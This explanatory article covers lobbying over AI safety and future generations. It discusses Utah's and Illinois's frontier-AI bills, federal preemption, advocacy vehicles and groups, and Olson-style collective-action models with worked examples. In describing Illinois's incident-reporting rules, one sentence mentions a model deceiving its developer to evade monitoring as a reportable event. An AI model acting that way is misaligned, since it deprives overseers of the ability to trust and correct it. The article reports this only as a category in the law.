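# Organised Advocacy and Lobbying for AI Safety and Future Generations

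## What do advocates for AI safety and for future generations want, and how do they lobby?

In organised advocacy for AI safety and for future generations, nonprofits, campaigners, donors and a few companies press governments to protect everyone whom a serious accident or misuse of advanced AI could harm, as well as people not yet born. One contest over such protections concerned Utah's HB 286, which Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed in early 2026. The bill would have made the largest AI developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and risks to children. Its main duties would have applied to companies that had used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model and had taken in at least $500 million the year before, according to the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). Only a handful of companies are that big.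 The bill would have protected minors who talk to popular chatbots and, more broadly, anyone who might be caught in a disaster that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or destroyed over $1 billion of property. On 12 February the White House called the bill "unfixable" in a one-sentence memo to Utah, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). The state House then set the bill aside without a final vote, over the protests of a parents' group, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026).

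The developers in this story have a concentrated interest, which a few actors share, each with a large stake. The public has a diffuse interest, which many people share, each with a small or uncertain stake. A developer can estimate what a new reporting duty will cost. A resident of Provo cannot work out how much a published safety plan lowers her chance of dying in an AI-assisted attack, and the reduction is probably very small.

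Lobbying is the attempt to influence a decision by legislators or officials, usually by talking or writing to them directly. Advocacy is broader and also includes research, advertising, protest and work with the press. A coalition is a group of organisations that agree to push for the same thing while keeping their own members and money.

### Safety as a public good

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* defines a public good, in the economic sense, as something non-rivalrous (one person's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (nobody can keep others from benefiting). National defence is the standard example. Safety from AI accidents fits the definition fairly well. If a developer stops its model from helping someone build a biological weapon, the people who would have caught the disease benefit without having bought anything from that developer, and any number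 of them can benefit at once.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) explains why markets may supply too little AI safety. A developer pays the whole cost of a safety measure but gets only part of the benefit, and each developer or country can hope to free-ride on the precautions of others. Scientists who met in Venice in 2024 also called AI safety a global public good when they argued for global governance of AI risks in a joint statement, reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

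The public-good argument is weaker where customers will pay for safety. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust in training data, concedes that the incentive to skimp on safety depends on how customers respond to it. A company can charge for a chatbot that gives sound medical advice, so it has a commercial reason to make one. It's much harder to charge for the biological-weapon safeguard, because most of the people it protects are not customers. The argument is therefore strongest for rare disasters that harm outsiders, which are what the frontier AI bills cover. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that talk of shared responsibility should not excuse the few developers and states with real control over advanced AI.

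A law that makes AI safer is also a public good. People can benefit from it without having helped to pass it, which economists call free riding.

The public that faces AI risk today is scattered and busy, but its members can vote, give money, join a group or call a legislator. People not yet born can do none of this, nor can they complain about a decision or sack a spokesman who gets their wishes wrong. When British parliamentarians launched a group on future generations in 2018, CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, quoted Natalie Jones, one of the Cambridge students who ran the group, as saying that future generations "have neither a voice nor a vote". Anyone who lobbies for them practises proxy representation, which means speaking in politics for people who cannot speak for themselves. The two constituencies overlap, since an AI catastrophe could damage or end the prospects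 of later generations, but plenty of advocacy for future people concerns climate, debt or pensions rather than AI.

### What the advocates ask for

The most common demand is disclosure. Illinois wrote a version of it into law in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Act requires each large developer to write, follow and publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining which capabilities it would treat as dangerous, what it will do when a model reaches them, how it protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) from theft, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It sets its own danger thresholds and may redact trade secrets.

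Incident reporting rules require developers to tell the government when something goes wrong. Illinois gives them 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger. The incidents include a loss of control that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Fiefia's bill in Utah allowed 15 days in ordinary cases but also covered serious harm to children by chatbots. Both bills would also protect employees who report dangers, because outsiders rarely see what happens inside an AI company.

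Audits are meant to check that a developer follows its published plan. Illinois is the first state to require one every year, from 2028. The text that passed the Senate forbids the auditor and developer to hold a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that helped shape the law, points out a larger gap. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own plan, but a company could follow a weak plan perfectly and still release something dangerous. Wisor therefore wants outsiders to judge the risks of the models themselves. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" with no national standard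 to follow. Both criticisms stem from the lack of an agreed test for whether a model is safe.

Liability means that a developer pays for the harm it causes. A disputed Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have shielded developers from claims over disasters such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. According to the official synopsis of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), the shield would apply only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI backed the bill. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". SB 315 also does little to help victims, since it leaves enforcement to the state attorney general and, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, creates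 no right for private citizens to sue.

Some advocates want governments to be able to stop the development or release of AI systems altogether. A moderate version would let governments block particular models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked for this in November 2026, along with incident reporting and liability rules. Groups such as PauseAI go further and want governments to agree internationally on a general pause in training more powerful systems. A pause would stop companies from developing the systems they hope to sell, whereas a requirement to publish a plan would let them carry on much as before.

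Advocates for future generations mostly ask for institutions and procedures. One is a commissioner who presses public bodies to consider the long term, as in Wales. Another is a permanent parliamentary committee, like Finland's Committee for the Future. A third is a long-term impact check, which requires a ministry to assess, before a policy goes ahead, how it will affect people decades from now. These measures aim to get governments to consider the interests of future people, and they seldom forbid anything.

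### The case for one light standard

Few of the organised opponents argue that AI needs no oversight. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, agreed at a December 2026 panel that AI needs more oversight (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He objects to fifty states writing different rules. He gave the example of online safety laws that order companies to verify users' ages while other provisions restrict the personal data they could use to do it. Opponents would prefer a single, light federal standard.

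They also make arguments about speed and competition. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) makes the libertarian argument that large companies with legal departments can handle many different state laws but start-ups can't, and that readers should therefore ask why Anthropic, a large company, is calling for regulation. CCIA's chief economist estimates that a single standard would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) pointed out. President Trump has said that letting states add their own rules is too risky in a race with China for AI superiority, according to an Associated Press report published by Fox 32 Chicago,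 *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*.

The start-up argument is a serious objection to broad state laws that cover ordinary businesses, such as Colorado's rules for AI in hiring and lending. It is a much weaker objection to HB 286 or SB 315, whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies SB 315 binds, both supported it, which suggests they did not expect it to slow them down much. Their support does not address the worry about fifty versions of SB 315, and it is little evidence of how a pause would affect competition with China.

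### Preemption

The legal route to a single standard is preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. It generally takes an act of Congress. Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states, but it did not itself cancel any state law. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, made the same point about the limits of presidential power in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025).

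The effect of a preemption clause depends on its wording. A federal ceiling stops states from going further than Congress did, while a federal floor lets stricter state laws survive. Without a clause, state law still gives way where it conflicts with federal law, for instance where a company cannot obey both. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026 on the most powerful models, began close to a ceiling. It would have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline that turned the clause into a floor.

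Preemption can also be part of a trade. An earlier draft by the same sponsors would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI, while leaving states free to regulate its use. In return, the largest developers would have faced binding safety plans and an outside audit every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). So a safety group's position on preemption has to depend on what Congress would put in place of the state rules. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep fraud, deepfakes and children's safety for the states, but he thinks a three-year freeze is far too long for a technology that changes this fast.

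### The legal forms of advocacy

Advocates can use several kinds of organisation under American tax and election law, and serious campaigns tend to use more than one. Donors to a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can get a tax deduction, but the charity may lobby only as a limited part of its work (charities that choose the fixed spending formula may spend at most $1 million a year on it) and must not support or oppose candidates. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit may lobby without limit and do some election work. It can generally keep its donors private, but they get no tax deduction. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it must disclose its donors and may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

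The disclosure rule is easy to get around. A 501(c)(4) can give money to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit's name but not its donors. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* shows that both camps in the AI fight have paired the two kinds of organisation. Leading the Future, the main industry-backed super PAC, has ties to a 501(c)(4) called Build American AI. On the other side, Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), has ties to one super PAC for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both.

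In Britain, charities may campaign for a change in the law if it serves their charitable purpose, but they may not back a party. Much specialist advocacy goes through all-party parliamentary groups, informal cross-party groups of MPs and peers who share an interest. These groups cannot make law, but they offer access to parliamentarians. An outside organisation may run a group's secretariat, which arranges meetings and often drafts reports. Students ran the secretariat of the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, with CSER as host.

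The European Union relies on disclosure to regulate lobbying. Organisations that lobby its institutions enter their aims, funding and lobbying costs in the Transparency Register and accept a code of conduct. They must register to meet European commissioners and to get some other kinds of access. The register does not limit how much they spend.

### The main organisations

The AI companies don't split into fixed camps. Anthropic funds Public First Action, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the main funders of Leading the Future, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI*. Yet the two companies took the same position on SB 315.

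| Organisation | What it is | What it seeks |
|---|---|---|
| Secure AI | US nonprofit | State laws on safety plans, incident reports and audits |
| Encode | US nonprofit with young founders | State and federal AI safeguards |
| Center for AI Safety | US research nonprofit with a lobbying arm | Lower risk of catastrophe from AI |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | US 501(c)(4) | Federal AI safeguards |
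| Public First Action | US 501(c)(4) with linked super PACs | Candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards |
| Future of Life Institute | US nonprofit | Limits on the most powerful systems |
| PauseAI | International volunteer movement | A global pause on training more powerful systems |
| ControlAI | London campaign group | Binding rules on superintelligent AI |
| The Future Society | Nonprofit active in Brussels | Strong EU rules for general-purpose AI |
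| Electronic Privacy Information Center | US privacy group | Federal rules that match the strongest state ones |
| Parents RISE! | US parents' group | Child-safety duties for AI companies |
| All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations | Cross-party group in the UK Parliament | Less short-termism in policy |
| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | Public office | Long-term thinking in Welsh public bodies |
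| Leading the Future | US super PAC | A national approach and lighter regulation |
| American Technology Excellence Project | Meta's US super PAC | Defeat of strict state AI bills |
| CCIA | US trade group | One national standard |
| TechNet | US coalition of technology executives | National standards before mandatory audits |

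## Why does collective-action theory expect diffuse interests to lose?

Collective-action theory is the study of when people who want the same thing will work together to get it. Its best-known argument, made by the American economist Mancur Olson in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), is that rational, self-interested people in a large group will usually do nothing for their common goal, even if all of them want it and agree on how to get it. Political scientists of his day had mostly assumed that people with a common interest would organise to pursue it, much as an individual pursues his or her own.

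### Olson's argument

Olson started from a competitive market, such as one in which thousands of farmers grow wheat. They would all earn more if they all grew less, because the price would rise. But a farmer who cuts his own crop barely moves the price and has less wheat to sell, so nobody cuts. The same problem arises when the farmers need money for a lobby to persuade Congress to support the price. One farmer's $100 will almost certainly not decide whether the lobby succeeds, and if the lobby does succeed, he gets the higher price whether he paid or not, so each farmer is better off keeping his $100.

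A farm lobby is therefore a public good among farmers, and each of them has a reason to free-ride.

Olson considered two objections. The first is that a farmer might keep paying because he fears that the others will stop if he stops. Olson answered that in a large organisation one missing subscription doesn't noticeably raise anyone else's bill, so nobody reacts to it. The second is that people give out of loyalty or conviction. Olson answered that no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary gifts, even though states can draw on patriotism, ideology and a common culture. This answer is weaker than it looks, because a government needs a large share of national income, whereas a campaign may need only a small gift from one sympathiser in a thousand.

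Olson had to explain why large lobbies existed in 1965. He thought they survived on selective incentives, which reward people who contribute or penalise those who don't. A union can make membership a condition of the job, for example, and a professional association can offer its members cheap insurance. A group that has gained members and money this way can also lobby, so Olson called the political power of large groups a "by-product" of their other activities. AI safety groups would find this hard to copy because they can't make anyone join and have little to sell that people couldn't get elsewhere.

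Small groups organise more easily because one member's share of the benefit may exceed the cost of the whole campaign. That member will pay for all of it if nobody else does. Olson called a group with at least one such member "privileged". In an "intermediate" group, nobody would pay the full cost alone, but the others would notice if any one member stopped paying. Olson thought theory could not settle whether its members would strike a bargain. In a "latent" group, no single contribution makes a noticeable difference to anyone, so Olson expected it to get nothing without selective incentives.

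Both the number of members and the inequality of their stakes matter. A group of a thousand may be privileged if one member has an enormous stake, but it is probably latent if all the stakes are equal.

### A worked example

A simple model makes the argument more exact. Suppose the members of a group spend G dollars between them on influencing a decision. Member i values the resulting influence at v_i ln G, where v_i is the size of i's stake and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm makes each extra dollar less useful than the one before: going from $1 million to $2 million is worth as much as going from $10 million to $20 million. Each member pays only for his own contribution, g_i, so what he is left with is

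v_i ln G − g_i

Another dollar from member i is worth v_i / G to him and costs him $1. He will therefore add money only while G is below v_i. The member with the largest stake, v_max, is the last to stop. When the total reaches v_max, everyone else would get back less than a dollar from giving another dollar, so they give nothing. The result is G = v_max, and the member with the largest stake pays all of it. (If several members tie for the largest stake, the total is the same, but the model does not determine how they split it.)

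The group as a whole would want more spending. To all its members together, another dollar is worth the sum of all the v_i divided by G, so their best level of spending is the sum of all the v_i.

In a hypothetical example, an AI safety rule would cost five firms $200 million each, or $1 billion in all. It would benefit 300 million people by about $33 each, or $10 billion in all, so it is a very good rule. A third hypothetical case adds one rich donor who values the rule at $50 million.

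| Side | Total stake | Largest single stake | Spending when members act separately | Best level for the side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms, against the rule | $1 billion | $200 million | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Public, for the rule | $10 billion | $33 | $33 | $10 billion |
| Public and one donor, for the rule | $10.05 billion | $50 million | $50 million | $10.05 billion |

The public has ten times as much at stake as the firms, but the firms outspend it by about six million to one. The firms also free-ride on each other and spend only a fifth of the $1 billion that would be best for them as a group, but that is still $200 million.

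The dollar amounts in this example are much too high, because the model treats the whole stake as if it were worth spending on influence. If influence were worth a hundredth as much to everyone, both sides would spend a hundredth as much and the ratio would stay the same. The model also leaves out that one side's spending may provoke the other's.

Two other simplifications favour the public. The model leaves out the cost of setting up an organisation, which Olson stressed usually makes the first unit of a collective good expensive, and $33 would not cover it. The model also rules out a deal between the firms. Three hundred million people could not coordinate their spending, but five executives could meet, agree on a budget and check who has paid, which could raise the firms' spending towards $1 billion.

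The donor's $50 million cuts the firms' advantage from a factor of six million to a factor of four, and in Olson's terms it turns a latent group into a privileged one. Everyone else still pays nothing, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He thought this helped to explain why large countries seem to bear more than their share of the cost of NATO. The public's lobbying budget now depends on how much the donor cares, and doubling the benefit to everyone else would not increase it.

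### Does a bigger group do worse?

Olson summed up his view by writing that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests," a line that later economists attacked. In the model, the line is true if it means that a larger group falls further short of what would be best for it, but not if it means that a larger group gets less of what it wants. If the public doubles to 600 million people with $33 at stake each, its total spending stays at $33, while the amount that would be best for it to spend doubles to $20 billion.

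Part of the answer is Olson's distinction between "exclusive" and "inclusive" collective goods. An exclusive good is fixed in supply. If firms agree to keep a price high, for example, every sale that a newcomer makes is one that an existing firm loses. Lobbying organisations generally welcome new members because the goods they seek, such as lower taxes for an industry, are inclusive, or largely non-rivalrous.

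Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, worked within Olson's framework and found that Olson's claim about the total amount holds only for exclusive goods. For inclusive goods, the total rises with group size. A member who benefits from other people's contributions is a little better off, as if his income had gone up, and he spends part of that gain on the collective good. He therefore cuts his own contribution by less than the others have given. The model above leaves out this income effect, which is why its total stays flat. With exclusive goods, crowding has the opposite effect, because each new member leaves less for the rest.

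Olson came close to this point in a footnote, where he allowed that a large group might get a small amount of a collective good if the cost did not rise as people joined, since the original provider would still have a reason to pay. He dismissed the case as "surely empirically trivial", but it doesn't seem trivial for legislation, because lobbying for a bill that protects 300 million people costs about as much as lobbying for one that protects 3 million. The sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988) likewise argued that Olson's claim about size fails for goods with what economists call jointness of supply, which is much the same as non-rivalry.

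Olson also expected large groups to struggle because finding people, reaching an agreement and running an organisation cost more as the group grows. Chamberlin's result does not refute this argument, because the analysis sets aside fixed costs of this kind.

Esteban and Ray (2001) made the most general correction in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, which models groups competing with each other for a prize. They began by pointing out that if small groups really were stronger, a ruler who tried to divide and conquer his enemies would make them more dangerous. They also observed that people who lobby for pensions or benefits tend to form broad alliances, although by Olson's logic they should splinter into ever narrower ones.

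Olson's argument assumes that the hundredth unit of effort is as easy for a member to give as the first. That may be roughly true of money for someone who can borrow easily, but it isn't true of time. There are only 24 hours in a day, and each hour given up is harder to spare than the last, so a thousand people can give an hour each much more easily than one person can give a thousand hours.

To see the effect, suppose that a contribution of g costs its giver g²/2 instead of g, and that all n members have the same stake, v. Each member now gives until v / G = g. Since G = ng, each gives √(v/n) and the total is √(nv). If the group becomes four times as large, each member gives half as much but the total doubles. The best total for the group, n√v, becomes four times as large, so the shortfall still grows.

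Esteban and Ray proved a stronger result for their contest between groups. If costs rise at least as steeply as in this example, the larger group is more likely to win, even when members must divide the prize. If costs rise less steeply, the larger group still has the advantage if enough of the prize is non-rival within the group. They expected big coalitions in conflicts among poorer people, who give time, and small ones in conflicts among the rich, who give money.

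Evidence on group size is mixed, and none of it covers groups nearly as large as a national public. *Group Size and Collective Action* (Agrawal and Goyal) studied 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that guard community forests, and found that medium-sized villages did much better than small or large ones. *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1991) reported experiments with groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 people, whose results contradicted the widely held view that larger groups are worse at providing public goods. The experiments are probably the better guide to lobbying for a law, because villagers use up a forest's wood, whereas one person's benefit from a law usually leaves no less for others.

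AI safety resembles the inclusive case, since protecting one person takes nothing from anyone else. The public's size is therefore no reason to expect it to lobby less in total than a small town would. But the total may be tiny for both, and in a country of 300 million it is a much smaller fraction of what the protection is worth. Volunteers who give their evenings fit Esteban and Ray's assumptions better than donors do. The AI companies are also an inclusive group when they lobby against a rule that would bind them all, so they too gain from recruiting allies.

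### What firms want from regulators

Olson's theory concerns who will pay to lobby. The Chicago economist George Stigler used similar reasoning to ask what industries get from governments. According to a ProMarket (2022) retrospective on his work, the idea came out of his research with Claire Friedland on electric utilities. That research had found no evidence that regulation lowered prices for consumers. Stigler proposed in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly to benefit it. Economists now call this regulatory capture.

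Stigler listed four ways in which an industry might want to use the government's power to coerce people, which no private firm lawfully has. It could ask for subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures that hurt rival products or help complementary ones, or fixed prices. He thought barriers were often worth more than cash. American oil import quotas cost the public about $5 billion a year, though he reckoned that refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But new refiners would have entered the industry to claim a share of the cash, whereas existing firms could keep the quotas to themselves.

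Stigler's main test concerned trucks. In the early 1930s every state limited their weight, and railways wanted tight limits because trucks were taking their short-haul business. Stigler compared the states and found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks and where the average rail journey was longer, which made trucks less of a threat to railways. Both findings fit his theory. He also found looser limits where roads were better, although the link was weak for six-wheel trucks. Since heavy trucks damage bad roads, this last finding suggests that legislators also paid some attention to the general public.

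Voters could in principle stop this. Stigler thought that a direct and informed vote would have ended the oil quotas. But holding a vote on every such question would be too expensive, so voters give representatives wide discretion and seldom follow what happens next, while the industry affected follows it closely.

Stigler accepted that some regulation clearly hurts the industry it covers, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, and he noted that politics gives small firms and outsiders more say than the market would. But his theory is hard to refute if rules that help an industry count as capture and rules that hurt it count as exceptions.

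If the theory applies to AI, large developers should favour rules that keep newcomers out, such as an expensive licence for anyone who wants to train a model. The Illinois law, SB 315, looks different because it spares smaller rivals. It gives developers freedom over their danger thresholds and auditors, as one would expect if they had shaped it, but a legislature might have written the same thing without their help. The liability shield that OpenAI backed and Anthropic opposed fits the theory better, because only the state could grant it. But the theory assumes that the industry has a shared interest, so it has trouble explaining why the two firms disagreed.

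### People not yet born

Future people are the extreme case of a diffuse interest. There may be very many of them, so their combined stake in avoiding a catastrophe could be vast, but none of them can contribute anything. In the model, each has a large v_i and a g_i fixed at zero. Suppose a billion people not yet born each value the safety rule at $1,000, another invented number. The best level of spending rises from $10 billion to just over $1 trillion, but without a donor, actual spending stays at $33.

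Future people can't contribute to lobbying now, so they aren't free riders, who could contribute but choose not to. The usual remedies for free riding don't work on them either. Nobody can tax them, sell them a magazine or make them join a union, and they can't promise to repay anyone who lobbies for them. Olson ended his book with the "forgotten groups" who suffer in silence. Unlike future people, living members of such groups might organise if somebody found the right incentive.

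Future people benefit when the living protect themselves from a catastrophe. They are worst off when a measure would burden the living and help only later generations, because then nobody alive has a selfish reason to support it. Any lobbying then has to come from people who care about those later generations. The amount will depend on how much they care, so it will be the same whether future generations have a trillion dollars at stake or a thousand times as much.

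### The groups that exist anyway

In *Free Riding and Collective Action* (1981), Schneider and Pommerehne distinguished two claims that economists have made about free riding. The weaker is that people will provide too little of a public good. The stronger, which they thought Olson seemed to support, is that people will sometimes provide none at all. The weaker claim has held up better. Environmental and consumer groups with large memberships have lobbied for decades on behalf of people who mostly never paid them, and selective incentives such as a magazine or a tote bag are hardly enough to explain why their members pay.

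Olson acknowledged this limit, writing that his theory could be extended to philanthropic organisations but was "not particularly useful" for studying them. This is a serious gap here because much advocacy for AI safety, and all advocacy for future generations, is at least partly philanthropic.

Patrons and political entrepreneurs who build groups for others partly explain how diffuse interests get organised, but not why ordinary members contribute. In the model, once the donor has spent her $50 million, another dollar from a citizen with $33 at stake brings that citizen less than a ten-thousandth of a cent, so a purely self-interested person would never send it. Yet people pay subscriptions to groups that already have rich donors, and volunteers give up their weekends for PauseAI.

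## How can diffuse interests organise and win?

Olson's theory explains why a large public rarely lobbies in proportion to what it has at stake, but some have won anyway. American consumers got a new drug law in 1938 after five years of resistance from much of the drug trade. People who breathed polluted air got the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required car makers to cut emissions from new cars by 90%. Theories of such victories differ on whether the public had previously lacked organisation, money, a leader, respectable allies or attention.

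### Countervailing power

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith gave an optimistic answer in *American Capitalism* (1952), 13 years before Olson's book. In a chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), he argued that economic power tends to produce an opposing power among the people subject to it, which he called countervailing power. He thought that in industries with only a few large firms, strong customers, suppliers or unions stopped a firm from overcharging its customers or underpaying its workers, rather than competitors, as economists had assumed.

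A company with market power makes large profits at other people's expense, which gives them a reason to organise in self-defence and a chance to take a share of the profits. Galbraith thought this explained why American unions were strong in steel and cars but almost absent from farming, where the typical farmer had little power over his workers and no unusual profits to share. In California, where large farmers did have such power, farm workers kept trying to organise.

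Galbraith's main example was the steel industry. In the early 1920s, steelworkers still had a 72-hour week, with a 24-hour stint every fortnight when the shifts changed. Galbraith attributed the creation of the United Steelworkers more to the industry's own power than to the skill of union leaders.

The main objection is that countervailing power does not arise by itself. The New York Review of Books wrote of a "supposed tendency" of the system to balance one mass of power with another. The steel companies were powerful for decades before they faced a lasting union. A national strike failed in 1919, and US Steel recognised a union only in 1937, two years after Congress protected the right to organise. Galbraith himself listed cases where countervailing power failed. House builders, for example, were too small to bargain with the powerful firms that sold them materials, so house buyers paid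 more. He conceded that countervailing power needs "a certain minimum opportunity and capacity for organization", which Olson thought large groups lacked. He later admitted he had carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme".

His point about intermediaries has held up better. American shoppers never had to organise against food manufacturers, because chain stores forced prices down to attract customers. In Scandinavia, consumer cooperatives did the same. The theory therefore predicts success where a powerful intermediary profits from defending the public. Large buyers of AI services could do this for their own customers, but they have little reason to protect anyone else.

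### Laws that help people organise

The law professors Andrias and Sachs (2021) accept that poor and working-class people often fail to organise unaided, and ask how the law could help. Their main example is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which guaranteed workers the right to organise and bargain collectively. Union membership grew rapidly in the following years.

They want similar laws for tenants, debtors and people who receive public benefits. These laws would grant an explicit right to organise, a steady source of money and information, places to meet without surveillance, and protection from retaliation. They would also give organisations power, such as a right to bargain, and protect protests and strikes. Tenants, for example, could form a union, collect its dues through the rent, make the landlord negotiate and hold a rent strike without fear of eviction.

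Laws about other subjects can have a similar effect. The Forge, a magazine for organisers, cites the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which obliged banks to serve local communities and so gave community groups a standard to hold them to. Several environmental statutes let citizens sue and recover their lawyers' fees. According to *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, Melnick's essay on environmental lobbying, some groups used the fees from one case to subsidise the next. The Illinois AI law, SB 315, does much less to strengthen its supporters, since it gives outside groups neither a right to sue nor a source of income.

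To enact these proposals, people who are too weak to win ordinary laws would first have to win a law that makes them stronger. Andrias and Sachs, in *Law and Organizing for Countervailing Power*, concede that this would be hard. They reply that governments respond to poorer people when their problems get public attention, and that states and cities can act first. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 fits this reply because it followed mass protests during the Depression. But it left out farm and domestic workers, many of them Black, so even if such a law passes, it may not reach the people who most need it.

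Organising to build countervailing power works best for people who already share an employer, a landlord or a lender. Fisk's *The Once and Future Countervailing Power of Labor* describes labour as one of the few movements that even aspired to build such power. The possible victims of an AI disaster have no workplace or landlord in common, so it is hard to see what organisation would collect dues from them.

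### Competition between pressure groups

Gary Becker, a Chicago economist, thought that a group's political success depends on how well it controls free riding compared with its opponents. In *A Theory of Competition among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983), one group wants a subsidy that another would pay for through taxes, and both spend money on political pressure. Since both suffer from free riding, a badly organised group can still win if its opponents are even less organised.

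Becker also argued that wasteful policies provoke more resistance. A tax or regulation usually costs the losers more than it gives the winners. The more the losers would lose for each dollar the winners gain, the more reason they have to fight the policy. Competition between groups should therefore favour policies that reach their goal with less waste.

A simple contest illustrates both points, although it is not Becker's own model. Suppose supporters of a rule spend x, opponents spend y, and the rule passes with probability x / (x + y). Let S be the stake on which the supporters act and T the stake on which the opponents act. Another dollar from the supporters is worth S·y / (x + y)² to them, so they stop when this equals one dollar. The opponents stop when T·x / (x + y)² equals one dollar. Both conditions hold only if x / y = S / T, so the chance that the rule passes is

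S / (S + T)

When a side's members act separately, only the largest single stake counts, as in the earlier model of free riding. The table below applies the formula to the same hypothetical safety rule, which five firms oppose and 300 million people support.

| Situation | Supporters' stake (S) | Opponents' stake (T) | Chance that the rule passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts separately | $33 | $200 million | Almost nil |
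| A donor values the rule at $50 million | $50 million | $200 million | 20% |
| The same donor, but the firms act as one | $50 million | $1 billion | 5% |
| The same donor, but the rule costs each firm $50 million | $50 million | $50 million | 50% |
| An organisation acts on 2% of the public's stake | $200 million | $200 million | 50% |
| Both sides act as one | $10 billion | $1 billion | 91% |

The public can have an even chance of winning without eliminating free riding, as long as it acts on a fiftieth of what it has at stake and the firms are free-riding too. Careful drafting also helps a great deal, because cutting the firms' costs to a quarter does as much good as finding a donor who cares four times as much.

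Airline deregulation is a standard example of diffuse interests winning. By the 1970s, federal control of air fares cost travellers far more than it earned the airlines, which had spent much of the gain competing through extra flights and better service. Congress voted to end the controls in 1978.

Becker's theory is weakest where people do not know that a policy is hurting them, because they will not press for change, however wasteful the policy is. It predicts that a safety rule will succeed if it costs the industry little relative to the harm it prevents and somebody is organised enough to ask for it.

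### Where the costs and benefits fall

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought capture theory was misguided. In the late 1970s he sent students to find out how regulatory agencies set and enforced their rules, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. He then sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs fall on a few people or on many. The examples below come from *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a teaching page.

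| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest group politics: two organised sides fight (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics: somebody must rouse the public against an organised opponent (closing a tax loophole) |
| **Diffuse costs** | Client politics: the beneficiaries lobby and few people object (river and harbour projects) | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much organisation (higher welfare spending) |

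In James Q. Wilson's scheme, an AI safety law such as Illinois's SB 315 is entrepreneurial politics, because its costs are concentrated and its benefits diffuse. The liability shield in the other Illinois bill, SB 3444, is client politics. Developers would save money, and the cost would fall on future victims, who cannot lobby against the shield because they do not yet know they will be victims. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter on the scheme, makes the same point about future victims of gun violence.

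The chapter also criticises Wilson for treating costs and benefits as fixed, when politics helps decide where they fall. It instead sorts issues by which side is organised. In the dispute over AI, for example, industry groups say that safety rules would harm everyone by slowing growth and helping China. Voters who believe this will see a majoritarian issue, with costs and benefits spread over the whole country. Advocates can reshape the issue too, for instance by adding rules on chatbots and children, which give parents an obvious stake.

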